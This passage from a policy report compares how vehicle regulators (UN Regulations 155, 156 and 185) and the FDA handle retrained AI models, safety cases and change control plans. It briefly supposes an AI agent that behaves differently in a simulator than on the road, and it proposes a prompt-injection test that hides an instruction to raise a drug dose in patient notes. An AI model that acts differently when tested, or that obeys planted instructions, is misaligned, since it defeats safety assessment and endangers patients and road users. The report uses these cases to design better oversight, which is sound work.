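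Surveys of vehicle makers and suppliers can show what the rules cost and which processes companies changed, and compliance studies can show how closely those processes match the text of the regulations, but neither measures security. Security companies publish yearly counts of reported attacks, but these also rise when more cars are connected or more researchers look for flaws.

None of this evidence shows whether Regulation 155 has reduced attacks or Regulation 156 has made updates safer. From July 2022 to July 2024, newly approved types had to comply with Regulation 155 while older types on sale did not. Authorities could use reports they already receive to compare successful attacks per million cars in the two groups, though they would have to adjust for newer cars having more connections that attackers could use. The effect of Regulation 156 is harder to study because it requires no yearly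 report. Makers do not have to tell the authority how many updates fail, although they must be able to tell drivers when one does.

### Whether the rules catch a change in learned behaviour

The definitions in Regulation 156 determine which changes to an agent it covers. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction", which includes the weights of a model stored in the car. It defines an update as a "package used to upgrade software to a new version", but an agent can change without such a package.

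| Change | Is it an update? | What the maker's records show |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sends a retrained model to its cars | Yes | A new version and checksum; the same RXSWIN if the approval is unaffected |
| The supplier replaces a model that runs on its own servers | Probably not, since no package reaches the car | Nothing, unless the supplier tells the maker |
| The agent adds to its memory, or its model learns in the car | Probably not, since there is no package or new version | Nothing, or a checksum that no longer matches |
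| Roads or websites change | No | Nothing |

If the register includes a checksum of the model's weights, a car that learns while in use will no longer match the register as soon as it learns something. The maker could leave the weights out, but then the car would pass the check however much its behaviour had changed. The simplest solution is to prohibit learning in the car and send all changes as updates.

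Even when a retrained model arrives as an ordinary update, the approval process can miss a decline in its safety. Suppose the old lane-change model requested an unsafe manoeuvre once in 5,000 lane changes, and the new one does so once in 500. The car still has the same function, speed limits and controls. If the maker repeats a track test with 20 lane changes, the new model has a 96% chance of completing it without an unsafe request. The maker could then conclude in good faith that the old approval still applies and leave the RXSWIN unchanged, even though unsafe requests had become ten times as frequent.

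Regulation 156 gives an authority ways to prevent this. The maker has to consider whether old test results still cover the car, and after retraining a model it should normally conclude that they do not and run new tests. The maker must also show that its processes for verifying and validating software are "appropriate". When auditing the update system, an authority could decide that a process for a trained model is appropriate only if it includes several thousand simulated runs or a step-by-step comparison with the old version's logs. It could do this without a change in the law. But another authority might accept much less, and the original Regulation 156, unlike Regulation 155, does not require authorities to share their criteria.

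Regulation 155 is a better template for changes that involve no update, because it requires makers to monitor cars in use and report at least once a year. An agent's maker could monitor unsafe requests the way it monitors attacks. However, the duty currently covers only cyber threats, so it would not cover a supplier's routine model upgrade that makes the agent worse unless the upgrade also created a security weakness. For automated driving, UN Regulation 185 adds duties to monitor safety more generally.

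UN experts on AI have drafted a paper for the World Forum's June 2026 session that takes some of its suggested practices from Regulations 155 and 156. The paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers risks in developing, testing and monitoring AI in regulated safety systems.

The Netherlands went further in October 2026 by proposing a separate management system for AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an authority would examine how the maker handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes to them and monitors them in operation. One aim is to avoid re-approving model updates. The proposal would fill a gap by letting an authority audit how a maker handles changes that are not delivered as an update package. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such an audit would not show how safe a particular new model is. Without re-approval,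 the authority would rely on the maker's own tests of that model. There is little evidence so far that a vehicle maker's certificate predicts how safe its updates will be.

The UN group responsible for Regulations 155 and 156 could provide a more cautious option. Its draft work plan, which runs to November 2029, includes a possible classification of software updates after registration. Retrained models that control driving could form a category that makers must always report to the approval authority, along with the results of their behaviour tests. The authority could accept most of these updates without running its own tests, but the maker would no longer be the only one to decide whether a new model still behaves like the approved one.

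## Vehicles: approving automated driving

UN Regulations 155 and 156 deal with cyberattacks and software updates, but neither specifies how well a car must drive itself. An authority can test a brake by measuring the stopping distance from a set speed, but no list of tests covers everything a self-driving car may meet in traffic. Regulators therefore rely partly on a written safety argument, which the manufacturer prepares and the authority examines.

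### EU rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, running a fixed route between two hubs, and parking without a driver. Two of its terms also appear in the later UN rules. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time, from steering to deciding when to overtake, but not the choice of destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day.

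Parts of the regulation still set numerical requirements, as a brake test does. For example, a vehicle that has to stop because of a fault should normally aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². For overall safety, the maker sets its own acceptance criteria, using accident data, the record of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. It must then show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The European Commission explained that makers' documents had to supplement the performance requirements and tests because automated driving was so complex.

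The vehicle must also record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, together with the software version running at the time. An investigator could tell which version of a lane-change model was involved in a crash, but the required data would not show what an agent had in its memory.

The scheme initially limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for valet parking and added set test scenarios for that use. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Testers take the smallest object the system must detect and place it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just after the start of a ramp. The car must stop before reaching it. The approval authority sets the pass and fail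 criteria.

Predefined test scenarios suit car parks because testers can anticipate most of what can happen there. Late detection also matters less at low speed, because a car braking hard from 30 km/h stops in about 4 metres, compared with 82 metres from 130 km/h.

The amended regulation requires carmakers to extend their safety management, through contracts or other arrangements, to any organisation involved in developing the driving system. Carmakers that buy AI models from suppliers can cite this duty when negotiating for technical access.

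### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that help control the car while the driver stays in charge. The driver has to keep watching the road, so the manufacturer can rely on the driver to correct the system's mistakes when arguing that the system is safe.

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, doubts that drivers will do this. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, it criticises the UN for letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. It argues that people become less attentive as a system becomes more capable, even though they remain legally responsible for everything the car does.

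This effect could make a better system more dangerous. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses one in 100 of them, so one goes uncorrected every 100,000 km. If an update makes mistakes ten times rarer but the driver now misses one in five, one goes uncorrected every 50,000 km. Tests of the software alone would show a large improvement. An assessor needs evidence about the driver and the system together, and new evidence after an update that changes how much drivers trust the system.

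### What Regulation 185 requires

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. Both cover systems that perform the whole dynamic driving task within their domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the same meetings approved 92 amendments that adapt other regulations to automated vehicles, as well as new amendments to Regulation 171.

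Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. This treaty procedure takes longer than the month or so that UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

One of the drafters' co-chairs told the World Forum that they relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The detailed descriptions below come from comments on the January draft of the GTR. Later changes to the draft of Regulation 185 were mostly editorial but also affected fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*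 (2026).

The safety management system covers development, production and use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that internal and external auditors must check it periodically. Like the certificates under Regulations 155 and 156, a good audit provides some evidence about the company but little about a particular car.

The safety case has to supply the rest. It consists of claims, arguments that support them and evidence for each argument, and together these must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Part of a case for a car agent that changes lanes on motorways might look like this:

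| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests an unsafe lane change less than once in 5,000 | 15,000 independent simulated lane changes without an unsafe request | The agent behaves differently in a simulator |
| Separate software blocks the unsafe requests | Proof of the rule; measured error rate of the sensors | The sensors miss motorcycles in spray |
| The car stops safely when it leaves its domain | Track tests in rain and fog | The car does not notice light snow |
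| The simulator is realistic | The same manoeuvres on a track give similar results | The track is always dry |

An assessor works mainly in the third column, looking for a defeater that the maker has not ruled out. General guidance can also be used in vehicle approval at this step. For example, Singapore's advice on limiting an agent's tools does not bind a carmaker, but if a claim depends on the agent not misusing a tool, the authority can ask what prevents misuse. Following the advice is one possible answer.

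The maker has to use simulation, track tests and drives on real roads, and show that its simulators are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, complained that the draft even covered the qualifications of individual simulation staff. The draft also let authorities run their own tests to confirm the maker's results.

The rules on driving itself are broad. The car must obey traffic law, and its driving "shall not cause" collisions, but Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. The car must also store safety-related data in a standard format that authorities can retrieve.

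After approval, the maker must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority. This could reveal that the retrained lane-change model makes unsafe requests in one of every 500 lane changes instead of one in 5,000, an increase that a short track test misses. If 10,000 cars each make 20 lane changes a day, unsafe requests rise from about 40 a day to about 400, and the maker can see the difference within a day.

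When the safeguard rejects a request, nothing happens on the road, so the maker will see the request only if it logs rejections. The draft's reporting thresholds included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. A rejected request causes neither, so the authority might not hear about the problem until the safeguard also failed.

### The competent and careful driver

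Regulation 185 requires a system to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The EU regulation compares the system with manually driven vehicles in general, a standard that seems easier to meet, although it mentions careful drivers as a source for the manufacturer's criteria.

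The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft did not define the baseline or how manufacturers should show they had reached it. The group preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk for now, but that is not much easier to measure.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed in July 2026, would let makers choose how to apply the concept. They could use a reference driver, look at the system's behaviour, or combine methods, with no approach preferred. They should explain how they apply the concept and take account of national differences.

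The choice of reference driver can decide whether a crash counts against the system. Suppose another vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower than the automated car. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared closes about 16 metres of that gap before matching the other vehicle's speed, and so avoids a crash. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 23 metres, and so crashes. If the automated car also crashed, a maker that had chosen the slower driver could argue that its system did no worse than a careful human.

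Crash records cannot establish before approval that automated vehicles are as safe as careful drivers. If careful drivers caused one fatal crash every 200 million km, then by the rule of three, automated vehicles would have to drive 600 million km without causing one to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each covering 100,000 km a year, would take four years to drive that far.

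The European Commission has therefore been studying indicators that respond sooner, such as short gaps and near misses. It tested two on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, and the time to collision would do so about 83% of the time. Even so, most alarms would be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. The data also come from human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster might follow more closely without being more dangerous.

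### Retrained and end-to-end models

Regulation 185 is meant to be technology-neutral, so a trained model has to reach the same level of safety as handwritten code. A safety case can show which evidence a change affects. If the manufacturer retrains the lane-change agent's model, the 15,000 simulated runs no longer count as evidence, but the proof that the safeguard works may still hold.

This depends on the system having separate parts. Some newer systems use an end-to-end design, where one AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding how to drive. Japan told the UN group in October that such systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. It also warned that investigators may be unable to see why the model made a decision, to reproduce that decision, or to find the cause of an accident. Retraining such a model could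 affect every claim in the safety case.

Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems and then decide whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. The group's list for its second phase also includes "system updates and thresholds" and the adaptation of software parameters, which suggests that the members consider the adopted text incomplete on these points. That phase begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group plans at least two rounds of amendments and expects to submit the last drafts by January 2029. Until then, each authority will have to use considerable judgement in deciding how much new evidence to require for a retrained model.

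The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised a similar question about the operational design domain. It wants makers to be able to adjust the domain in small steps without full recertification. That seems reasonable when a maker adds another stretch of the same motorway, but allowing driving in snow might invalidate most of the tests.

Another unsettled question is who should hold the approval when a carmaker buys its driving system from a specialist. The UK has suggested approving the system as a separate unit, as authorities already do for some other vehicle equipment. One audit could then cover many car models. But the UK also noted that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The same problems would arise with an AI agent whose supplier held the approval.

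### One text for two approval systems

The UN adopted two documents because countries belong to different agreements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ:

| | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | A template for national rules |
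| Who reviews the safety case | The type-approval authority | An assessor designated by the country |
| Recognition abroad | Other countries that apply it accept the approval | None under the GTR itself |

The technical requirements are largely the same under type approval and self-certification, so a maker can build one safety case for both. In a type-approval country, an authority examines the case before the car goes on sale. A self-certification country could instead require the maker to keep the case and produce it for an audit.

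Members of the 1998 Agreement don't have to copy the GTR, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each is expected to start a national process and to explain in writing if it cannot adopt the text. China is writing more detailed national rules based on the draft.

The United States will find the GTR difficult to adopt because US vehicle standards must be objective. Sidley predicts that the country "almost certainly will not" turn the GTR into US regulations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which supported the GTR's adoption at the UN, suggested putting any duty to write a safety case into a separate documentation rule, which need not meet the objectivity requirement. It opposed review before sale, arguing that this is type approval and that NHTSA has no power to do it.

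NHTSA has started with voluntary guidance. In July it asked for comments on proposed topics, including safety cases and safety management, and the comment period runs until July 2027. A US manufacturer can therefore prepare a safety case for Europe without being required to write one for the US.

The alliance also feared that American courts would give plaintiffs access to safety cases. A useful safety case records what the maker is unsure about, and engineers may leave out their doubts if a lawyer could later read them to a jury.

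### The UN group on AI and the industry's specification

In March 2025 the UK and Germany proposed a separate UN group on AI. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they said that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but that approval authorities and technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers had developed them. They also said that regional AI rules that apply across sectors might not suit the automotive sector. The EU, which has such rules, supported the proposal but insisted that the group's work should not prejudge whether binding requirements were needed.

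The group's draft reference document of June 2026 lists common uses of AI in regulated safety systems, the risks at each stage and ways to manage them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, seven of the risks apply throughout the system's life, including poor documentation and traceability, weak governance, and "process drift", presumably a team's gradual departure from its written procedures. The other risks apply to particular stages, such as defining the use, training the model, managing data, testing and monitoring.

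This document translates general AI guidance into the terms of one sector, but it describes illustrative practices and doesn't set limits that a car could fail. Sweden pointed out in March 2026 that authorities would eventually need to know how to assess the use of AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) records that the draft was unfinished in June and that the group asked for an extension to June 2027, by which time Regulation 185 will probably have been in force for several months.

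The industry has its own adaptation, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It extends two older vehicle safety standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. A trained model's failure to detect a pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448, even though nobody designed the model to fail that way. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on setting safety requirements for a model, choosing its data, testing it, monitoring it in use and arguing that it is safe.

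A maker can use that argument in its safety case under Regulation 185. However, the specification is voluntary and provisional. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO must eventually convert into a full standard or withdraw.

### How much the safety case leaves open

There are only a few fixed tests, and makers can prepare for them. A maker that knows the 20 manoeuvres in a track test can tune its system to pass, much as Volkswagen's engineers did with the emissions test. A safety case has to cover every condition in which the system will drive, and the maker must reassess the hazards when monitoring finds new ones. Legislators who require a safety case also don't have to rewrite the rules each time the technology changes.

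In exchange, the maker can choose the domain, the acceptance criteria, the reference driver and most of the scenarios. The authority then decides whether the evidence is enough, without a number to compare it with. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that the duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations creates "an infinite test space". It was worried that authorities would keep asking for more evidence, but an authority could also accept too little because the duty is so vague.

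Leniency is the more serious problem under mutual recognition, because if one authority approves a car on thin evidence, the other countries that apply Regulation 185 have to accept the approval. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competences of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The UK replied that it applied only to those that grant one. The UK has since found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

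The drafters responded with an interpretation document, which should lead manufacturers and authorities to apply the rules in the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it explains the requirements and gives examples but adds no obligations. Experts dealt with nearly 60 requested changes to the document at a July meeting, and the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 takes effect.

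The document will probably reduce disagreements about what a requirement means. It does less to settle how much evidence is enough, since it adds no obligations and treats every approach to the central benchmark as equally good. Under the July proposal, makers should still explain their choice of approach, so an authority can at least ask why a reference driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

The valet-parking rules point to a way to limit this discretion. Authorities could keep the safety case but add a minimum set of scenarios that every system has to pass, with criteria that the maker does not choose. In September, the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which could help build such a set. Authorities would need to keep some scenarios secret, or makers would train their models on them.

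## Medical devices: approving planned changes and generative AI

UN Regulation 185 leaves each vehicle authority to decide how much new evidence a retrained model needs. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can agree on that evidence with FDA before the first sale through a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Such plans suit a model that does one task. Generative AI is harder to plan for because it accepts open-ended requests, and another company may decide when the underlying foundation model changes. FDA is still consulting on how to handle generative AI.

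### What the US statute allows

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to submit a supplement to its premarket approval or a new 510(k) notification to FDA. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan FDA has already accepted. FDA had accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), so the statute partly confirmed existing practice.

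FDA can clear a plan for changing a 510(k) device only if the device is safe and effective without the changes. A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak model onto the market by promising to retrain it later. The device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device the manufacturer compared it to.

Under the U.S. Code, only the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes under a plan can serve as a predicate. Otherwise, a competitor could claim equivalence to a fifth retrained version that no reviewer had examined, and then retrain its own product five times.

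### A plan for a detection model

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact. The guidance covers the 510(k), premarket approval and De Novo routes. De Novo is for new types of device that have no predicate but don't need full premarket approval.

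Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Its sensitivity, the share of scans with a bleed that it flags, is 93%. Its specificity, the share of scans without a bleed that it leaves alone, is 90%. The plan might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the model up to four times a year on new scans from the scanner types already authorised |
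| Test protocol: data | Collect scans from at least ten hospitals; keep test scans out of training |
| Test protocol: retraining | Keep the model's design and change only its weights |
| Test protocol: performance | Test on 500 scans with a bleed and 1,000 without; the 95% confidence interval must start at 90% or higher for sensitivity and 85% or higher for specificity |
| Test protocol: release | Tell hospitals what changed; keep the old version ready to restore |
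| Impact assessment | Retraining could improve the average but miss more small bleeds, so report these separately |

The first retrained version flags 470 of the 500 bleeds and does not flag 890 of the 1,000 other scans. Its sensitivity is 94.0% (interval 91.6% to 95.8%) and its specificity is 89.0% (interval 86.9% to 90.8%). This version passes both tests, so if it also meets the rest of the protocol, the company can release it without asking FDA.

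The second version flags 456 bleeds, or 91.2%, but it fails because the lower end of the interval is 88.4%, which is below 90%. Hospitals therefore keep the previous version.

A version can pass and still be worse in one respect. In a hospital that scans 1,000 patients a month, 50 of them with a bleed, the first retrained version would miss about 3.0 bleeds a month instead of 3.5, but it would raise about 105 false alarms instead of 95. FDA accepts such trade-offs in advance when it accepts the plan, and the limits cap their size.

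The limits need to be fixed rather than set relative to the previous version. If each version could be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 93% to 83% without failing a test. The company should also limit how many candidate models it tests. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 2% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck, but if the company tried 20 such models on separate samples, the chance that at least one passed would be about 33%.

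### Changes outside the plan

| Change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more scans from an authorised scanner type | Yes, if the new version passes |
| Support a new scanner type | No, unless the company adds it to the plan with its own tests before authorisation |
| Detect skull fractures as well | No, because this gives the device a new purpose |
| Examine children's scans, if FDA authorised it for adults | No, because the test scans came from adults |
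| Lower the sensitivity limit to 88% | No, because this changes the plan itself |
| Replace the model with a general-purpose foundation model | No, because the plan covers only new weights for the same design |

A change outside the plan doesn't always require a new submission. FDA's ordinary rules on device changes apply, and they let the manufacturer document a minor change in its own files. The guidance includes a flowchart for this decision (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). But a manufacturer that released the failed second version couldn't treat that as a minor paperwork issue, because the plan is part of the device's marketing authorisation.

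Manufacturers have used these plans for changes other than retraining. Innolitics' *PCCPs*, a guide by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, lists plans for new hardware inputs, new genetic variants in laboratory tests, and revised thresholds for deciding whether bacteria resist an antibiotic. Each change is narrow, and the manufacturer can describe it beforehand. These are a consultancy's examples, so they show what FDA has accepted but not how common plans are among the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices it has authorised.

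Such a plan could cover only some changes to an infusion pump's agent. The manufacturer could plan to add drugs to the agent's library, with a dose test for each. But it could hardly describe a replacement foundation model that its supplier hasn't built yet. It could specify the tests the new model would have to pass, but FDA would then be authorising an unknown change based only on those tests. A plan also can't easily cover notes that accumulate in the agent's memory, because the manufacturer doesn't decide when or how they change.

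### The status of FDA's paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. On the paper's web page, FDA says it is not proposing policy changes or telling manufacturers what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the paper to show that its evidence is sufficient.

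The paper sorts software functions on a grid by what they do and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. A function may give information without directing anyone, direct a person to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act autonomously. The consequences range from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces some of FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash carries little risk, whereas advising a patient on an insulin dose carries a lot, even though both are only advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. FDA would judge a chatbot on whole conversations because a conversation may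 start with general information and end with the chatbot telling the patient what to do.

The pump's agent would be near the severe end of the consequence axis. The agent directs action or acts under supervision if a nurse confirms each rate. To reduce consent fatigue, the manufacturer could let the agent set rates within an approved range, but this would move it towards autonomous action and it might need stronger evidence.

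Covington notes that FDA hasn't yet said what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that if requirements rise sharply at a boundary, manufacturers will design their products to stay just below it. Gradual requirements would weaken that incentive but require more judgement from reviewers.

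### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

FDA's approach to testing borrows from medical training. Examiners can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor at work. For a device, the first stage would be benchmarking, which means large sets of non-clinical tests in ten areas. The table groups these areas and lists suggested tests for the pump's agent.

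| Group | What FDA would examine | Possible test for the pump's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (three areas) | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | Hide an instruction to raise the dose in a patient's notes |
| Clinical proficiency (four areas) | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Give a patient's weight in pounds and the dose in micrograms per kilogram |
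| Generalisability (two areas) | Consistency over repeated runs, and results for different groups of patients | Present the same patient 100 times, with the data in a different order |
| Agentic conduct (one area) | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors, asking a human before irreversible actions | Make the blood pressure tool return an impossible reading |

The last row overlaps with general guidance such as IMDA's advice on irreversible actions. FDA may turn that guidance into a test reviewers expect to see.

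FDA would test the finished device as hospitals will use it, not the foundation model alone. The manufacturer would set the pass criteria beforehand, and judges independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer would grade the answers. An AI model could be a judge if it were equally independent. Where there is no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. It also recognises that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data.

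The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take one of five forms:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it in a working hospital but hide its output from staff, which FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have it deal with actors playing patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective clinical study.

FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment would be a natural choice for the pump, because a bad rate couldn't reach a patient. But if the agent would have halved the dose and the nurse didn't, the blood pressure an hour later reflects the nurse's choice. Shadow deployment therefore tests the agent's first decision in each case much better than a sequence of its own decisions. It also can't show whether nurses would accept the agent's mistakes.

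The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks. This is reasonable, since a model can answer difficult clinical questions and still confuse two units. However, FDA's ten areas already separate calculation from knowledge, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Lenz (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Regulating a Moving Target*. A manufacturer normally derives its pass criteria from a specification of what the device must do, but FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. A safe dose is an obvious specification for the pump, but a general diagnostic chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

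### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade and would like most of the evidence to come after sale. It argues that a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. It adds that monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells services to these manufacturers, but its argument is sound for devices that change, because old test results are weak evidence of how a new model will perform.

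Monitoring is much weaker for rare, severe failures. Suppose 5,000 pumps each receive 50 proposed rates a day, and one proposal in 10,000 is an overdose. That makes 25 overdoses among 250,000 proposals a day. If clinicians review 500 random proposals a day, they will find one overdose every 20 days on average, and by then the agents will have proposed about 500 of them. Nurses or a dose limit may stop many of these, but then patients are relying on those safeguards rather than the monitoring.

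Repeating benchmarks works better when a supplier changes the model without notice. If the change made overdose proposals ten times as frequent, the pumps would produce 250 a day. A monthly benchmark might not reveal the change until after 7,500 such proposals, whereas a nightly one with several thousand runs could reveal it after about 250.

The trade therefore suits devices whose mistakes are frequent enough to find quickly and mild enough to correct. For the pump, FDA would do better to require strong evidence for the dose limit before sale and accept more uncertainty about less dangerous matters, such as how clearly the agent explains its proposals.

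In practice, FDA may not let data collected after sale fill gaps in the evidence. Lenz, who advises device companies, recalls that earlier FDA guidance also allowed this, but that the agency has been reluctant to do it. Manufacturers may also resist this approach. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation, the trade association AdvaMed opposed new monitoring duties for all AI devices and preferred to rely on existing quality rules.

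It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers' groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. A manufacturer could repeat benchmarks on its own, but it would need the hospital's patient records to find out whether a proposed dose harmed a patient.

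The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has explored similar problems with real products in its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox. Manufacturers, regulators and health service staff work together there on difficult questions, but taking part does not give a product approval. The pilot included a Philips tool that uses generative AI to draft the conclusions of radiology reports, and a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors hospital AI for drift. Work on a few products can show whether a monitoring method is practical, but a regulator would need far more cases to learn how often the method misses a dangerous fault.

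### Supplier changes and master files

FDA distinguishes changes by the device manufacturer from changes by the foundation model's developer. It is considering options for managing changes that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before release, with change control plans in between, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect a supplier's change.

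A contract can require the developer to give notice of changes to the model, and the device manufacturer can pay to keep using one fixed version. Neither gives the manufacturer access to the developer's trade secrets, such as details of the training data. FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would send confidential information to FDA, and manufacturers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission.

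The file might describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different patient groups and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. One file could support many devices, and FDA's reviewers could examine information that the manufacturers never see.

This would solve only part of the problem. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove its own device safe and effective. The pump's maker couldn't use confidential facts about the model to design better tests. For example, FDA might know that the model handles children's doses badly while the maker doesn't, and would need a way to ask for the missing test without revealing the confidential information.

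Developers also have little reason to take part, as FDA concedes. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that foundation models are generally not intended as medical devices. FDA therefore oversees the company that builds a model into a pump more directly than the company that trained it. Device manufacturers could give developers a reason to file by choosing suppliers that do. That would work best if several suppliers offered suitable models and FDA reviewed devices faster when a file existed.

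The EU relies more on compulsion, since the AI Act requires a written agreement between supplier and manufacturer. The US proposal protects trade secrets better, but suppliers can ignore it.

### FDA's questions on agents

FDA asks separately whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they carry out several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. It proposes no separate rules for agents, and some of those used in health care may not be medical devices.

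FDA has cleared at least one device built around a language model, a product from UpDoc that it cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational system around a fixed medical protocol, supervised by clinicians. The language model talks to the patient, while deterministic software contains the medical rules. This design resembles an agent with an independent safeguard, and FDA could check the fixed rules in the usual way. An agent that chose the treatment itself would be much harder to clear.

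### Comments and the next step

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in early November that the agency planned to develop a policy.

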